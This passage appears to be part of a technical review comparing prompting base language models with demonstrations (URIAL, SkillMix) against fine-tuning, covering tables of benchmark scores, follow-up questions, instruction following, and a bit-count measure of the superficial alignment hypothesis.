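With few examples, fine-tuning on SkillMix pairs worked about as well as putting the same pairs in the prompt. For Mistral, the two methods gave almost the same first-answer scores with up to 50 examples, and fine-tuning scored higher beyond that. For Llama, the prompt did better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match it. On the second answer, more examples in the prompt lowered the score, eventually below that of the base model without examples, while more fine-tuning raised it, even though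 every SkillMix conversation has only one question.

The researchers also measured how far each method changed Mistral's next-token probabilities over 25 SkillMix answers. URIAL changed them substantially only for the first few tokens. Fine-tuning on three examples had a larger effect, which lasted through the answer. As in Lin and colleagues' token-by-token comparison, the models were given the earlier part of a good answer, so the demonstrations soon had little to add. When a model writes its own answer, an early difference may have larger consequences.

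### Answers under the wrong questions

For the matching experiment, Zhao and colleagues used URIAL's three examples, then added the three that their search found. In the "shifted" condition, all the answers remain in the prompt, but each one follows the wrong question. In the random conditions, the answers belong to other instructions, either in the same category as the question (another coding problem, for instance) or in a different one. The table gives first-answer scores.

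| Demonstrations | Mistral-7B-v0.2, three | Llama-3.1-8B, three | Mistral-7B-v0.2, six | Llama-3.1-8B, six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions alone | 5.90 | 4.48 | 5.53 | 5.10 |
| Answers alone | 6.94 | 6.83 | 7.02 | 6.98 |
| Shifted answers | 5.04 | 5.69 | 5.59 | 2.13 |
| Random answers, same category | 6.24 | 6.26 | 4.63 | 5.49 |
| Random answers, other category | 4.13 | 3.73 | 1.50 | 4.36 |
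| Correct pairs | 6.99 | 6.95 | 7.43 | 7.81 |

With three examples, the answers alone did almost as well as the correct pairs. This supports task recognition over task learning, because a prompt without questions cannot show how answers depend on them. The questions alone did worse than no examples at all, perhaps because a list of questions suggests that another question comes next.

With six examples, the correct pairs scored higher than the answers alone, by 0.41 points for Mistral and 0.83 for Llama. The models may have learned something from the three additional pairs. But the search had picked those three because they raised the score on the same benchmark when used as complete pairs. Nobody searched for the best answers without questions, so the comparison favours the pairs.

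Mismatched answers did more harm here than random labels usually do in classification, where models keep most of the benefit of demonstrations even with random labels. This is not an exact comparison, because a random label is sometimes right and is a possible answer to the question even when it is wrong, while a mismatched answer can be as unrelated as a recipe given in response to an algebra question.

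Zhao and colleagues conclude that correct content matters but correct style matters more, since answers from another category usually did the most damage. But answers from the same category are also closer in topic to the question, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of style.

Either learning or recognition could explain the harm from mismatched pairs. The model may learn from the pairs that answers have nothing to do with their questions, and answer accordingly. But the pairs are also evidence about what kind of document the model is reading. Web pages sometimes lose their order when someone copies them, and some automatically generated pages never made sense.

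Suppose, with invented numbers, that an orderly transcript is 1,000 times as probable as a scrambled one before the model reads any examples. Let an answer ignore its question 1% of the time in an orderly transcript and 90% of the time in a scrambled one. Each mismatched pair then multiplies the odds in favour of scrambling by 90. After three of them,

$$\frac{P(\text{scrambled} \mid \text{prompt})}{P(\text{orderly} \mid \text{prompt})} = \frac{90^3}{1000} = 729$$

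and the most probable continuation is an answer about something else. The answers alone carry no such evidence, because they have no questions to contradict.

This is an argument about what could happen, not a finding. The scores also suggest that the models rarely ignored every question. A model that did should score close to the minimum of 1, and only two results in the table are near it. Those two follow no clear pattern, since six shifted answers sharply lowered Llama's score, while Mistral did slightly better with six than with three.

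### An experiment that would separate the explanations

To separate learning from recognition, experimenters could add a new rule to the question-answer pairs while keeping every answer relevant to its question. For example, an answer could end with a proverb if the user had written "please", and with a question otherwise. They would choose the rule at random, so that pretraining gives no reason to expect it. One prompt would contain the intact pairs, a second would shuffle the endings among the answers, and a third would leave out the users' questions.

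All three prompts would show the same style, and none would look like a scrambled document. If new answers follow the rule only after the intact prompt, the model must have used the pairs to find the rule. The same model's answers could still be equally good in other respects after all three prompts, which would mean that acting as an assistant did not depend on the pairs.

The effect of layout would need a separate test. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) describes a suitable method for base versions of two open models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. It uses three demonstrations in two forms with approximately the same content, one with lists and emphasis marks and one without. Testing each form with both intact and shuffled endings would show whether formatting changes how much a model learns from the pairs.

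### Follow-up questions and exact instructions

The second answers in MT-Bench show that a prompt of single exchanges doesn't demonstrate how to answer a follow-up. Lin and colleagues suggested that URIAL could handle longer conversations by adding the user's earlier exchanges to the prompt as further examples. But the examples in that prompt are unrelated to one another, so an earlier exchange would look like just another example, and the model would be unlikely to refer back to it.

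Zhao and colleagues tested demonstrations with a follow-up question and answer written by GPT-4o. For the fourth row of the table, they also added three two-turn examples from SkillMix, with a heading to separate them from URIAL's examples.

| Prompt | Second answer, Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Second answer, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 5.68 | 5.17 |
| URIAL | 5.55 | 5.31 |
| URIAL with follow-ups | 5.68 | 6.44 |
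| URIAL and three two-turn examples | 6.31 | 6.71 |
| Tuned version | 7.21 | 7.73 |

A base model can handle follow-up questions better when the prompt includes examples of them. Six two-turn examples worked no better than three, and neither base model matched its tuned version.

Imitating the style of the demonstrations can also keep a model from following the user's instructions. IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as using only lowercase letters or no commas. URIAL's examples are full of capital letters and commas, so a model that imitates them closely will break such rules. Huang and colleagues found that URIAL lowered Llama-2-7B's average accuracy on IFEval from 26.5% to 20.6%, while the tuned version reached 41.5%. URIAL made almost no difference to the accuracy of the model with 70 billion weights.

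On factual questions, the 70-billion-parameter base model scored 42.2% by itself, 34.3% with URIAL and 29.4% after tuning. The lower scores don't necessarily mean that the model knew less as an assistant, because the scoring counted only answers in the first sentence, which an assistant may use for a greeting.

### Abilities that are missing or hard to reach

A prompt cannot give a model abilities it lacks, but a poor result does not prove that the model lacks an ability. *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (Ponce and Etchegoyhen, 2025) compared larger and smaller models on Lin and colleagues' questions. The scores do not include safety.

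| Model | Question only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM, 9 billion | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| EuroLLM, 1.7 billion | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

With URIAL, the smallest Llama model scored more than a point lower than the larger one, but its tuned version scored less than half a point lower. Of the small model's answers with URIAL, 13.4% ran to the length limit or contained unrequested code. Six examples slightly narrowed the gap with its tuned version, but 12 or 24 widened it. The small model may already have had the ability but needed a different prompt to bring it out, or the tuning may have taught it.

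Mathematics is a clearer case of an ability that demonstrations fail to bring out. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), base models from the Olmo and Qwen3 families received four worked examples and then a short opening for their own answer. Adding the opening "Alright," raised Qwen3-14B-Base's accuracy from 52.3% to 83.0%, and gains across the four base models ranged from 16 to 43 percentage points. One word cannot teach mathematics, so these models could already solve many problems that they had failed with the worked examples alone. The tuned Olmo models gained almost nothing from such openings.

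Worked examples can lower a base model's score. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) tested five models on two sets of problems, counting a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. Examples raised the score in five of the ten cases and lowered it in the other five, although the paper concludes that base models benefit from examples. On school mathematics, Llama-3B rose from 56.7 to 73.9%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 97.7 to 93.0%.

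### Conventions the base model has not seen

Tuned assistants rely on special markers to show who is speaking and on fixed formats for calling other software, and pretraining may include neither. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish when its prompt contained the chat markers. But Huang and colleagues got good answers from Llama 2 base models with similar markers. Qwen3 has a special token for each marker that may have rarely appeared in pretraining, whereas Llama 2 probably processed the markers as ordinary text.

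*ContractBench* (2026) has 33 tasks that all require calls to software tools. Ten base models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights scored 0%, writing ordinary text instead of tool calls. The paper treats this as evidence that the ability comes from later training, but a model that does not produce the required format will fail every task, whatever else it can do. When Huang and colleagues tested the separate steps of using tools, such as planning and choosing a tool, Llama-2-70B scored 46.9 with URIAL and 41.3 after tuning.

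### How much information does it take?

A prompt that brings out an existing ability should need little information, while one that teaches a new ability may need much more. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measure the amount in bits. In their definition, a task $T$ is as complex as the smallest program that scores at least $\delta$ on it, given free use of a model's weights $\theta$:

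$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Under this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a pretrained model lets short programs perform many tasks that would otherwise need long ones.

No procedure can find the shortest program in general, so the researchers built many programs and kept the best at each length. Some contained a prompt, some a small set of examples for fine-tuning, and some a set of trained weights to add to the model. They counted the code as well as the data, and used the model itself to compress any text. The cost of a prompt is then roughly

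$$-\log_2 P_\theta(\text{prompt})$$

bits, which means that text the model expects costs little. A token with a probability of 1/8 costs three bits. At that rate, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cost 3,000 bits, in addition to 3,704 for the code that runs it.

Some abilities needed very little added information. A program of 3,992 bits, or about 500 bytes, raised the BLEU score of the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 on translation into French from 22.6 to 34.4. Since 500 bytes cannot hold much French vocabulary, most of what the model needed must already have been in its weights.

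Following exact instructions took a much longer program. On IFEval, the best success rate the researchers got from the same model was 68.5%, compared with 26.6% from a network with random weights. That took a program of about 25 million bits, or 3 megabytes. At three bits per token, a prompt of that size would have more than eight million tokens. Programs of 100,000 bits, which is much longer than a typical few-shot prompt, fell far short. But after Olmo 3's full post-training, making the program longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved the result.

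Vergara-Browne and colleagues read their results as support for the hypothesis, since 3 megabytes is tiny compared with the 23.7 terabytes of text used to pretrain the model. But 3 megabytes is still thousands of times more than a prompt like URIAL's would contain, and they do not say how short a program must be to count as superficial. The program lengths they report are also upper limits, because someone may find a shorter program.

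Olmo 3 may have learned part of the task during post-training, which, as the researchers point out, included data for the kind of instruction IFEval tests. The drop from 25 million bits to 10,000 therefore does not show that tuning only made an existing ability easier to reach. A short program for a tuned model shows that the weights now contain most of what the task requires, but it does not show when the model learned it.
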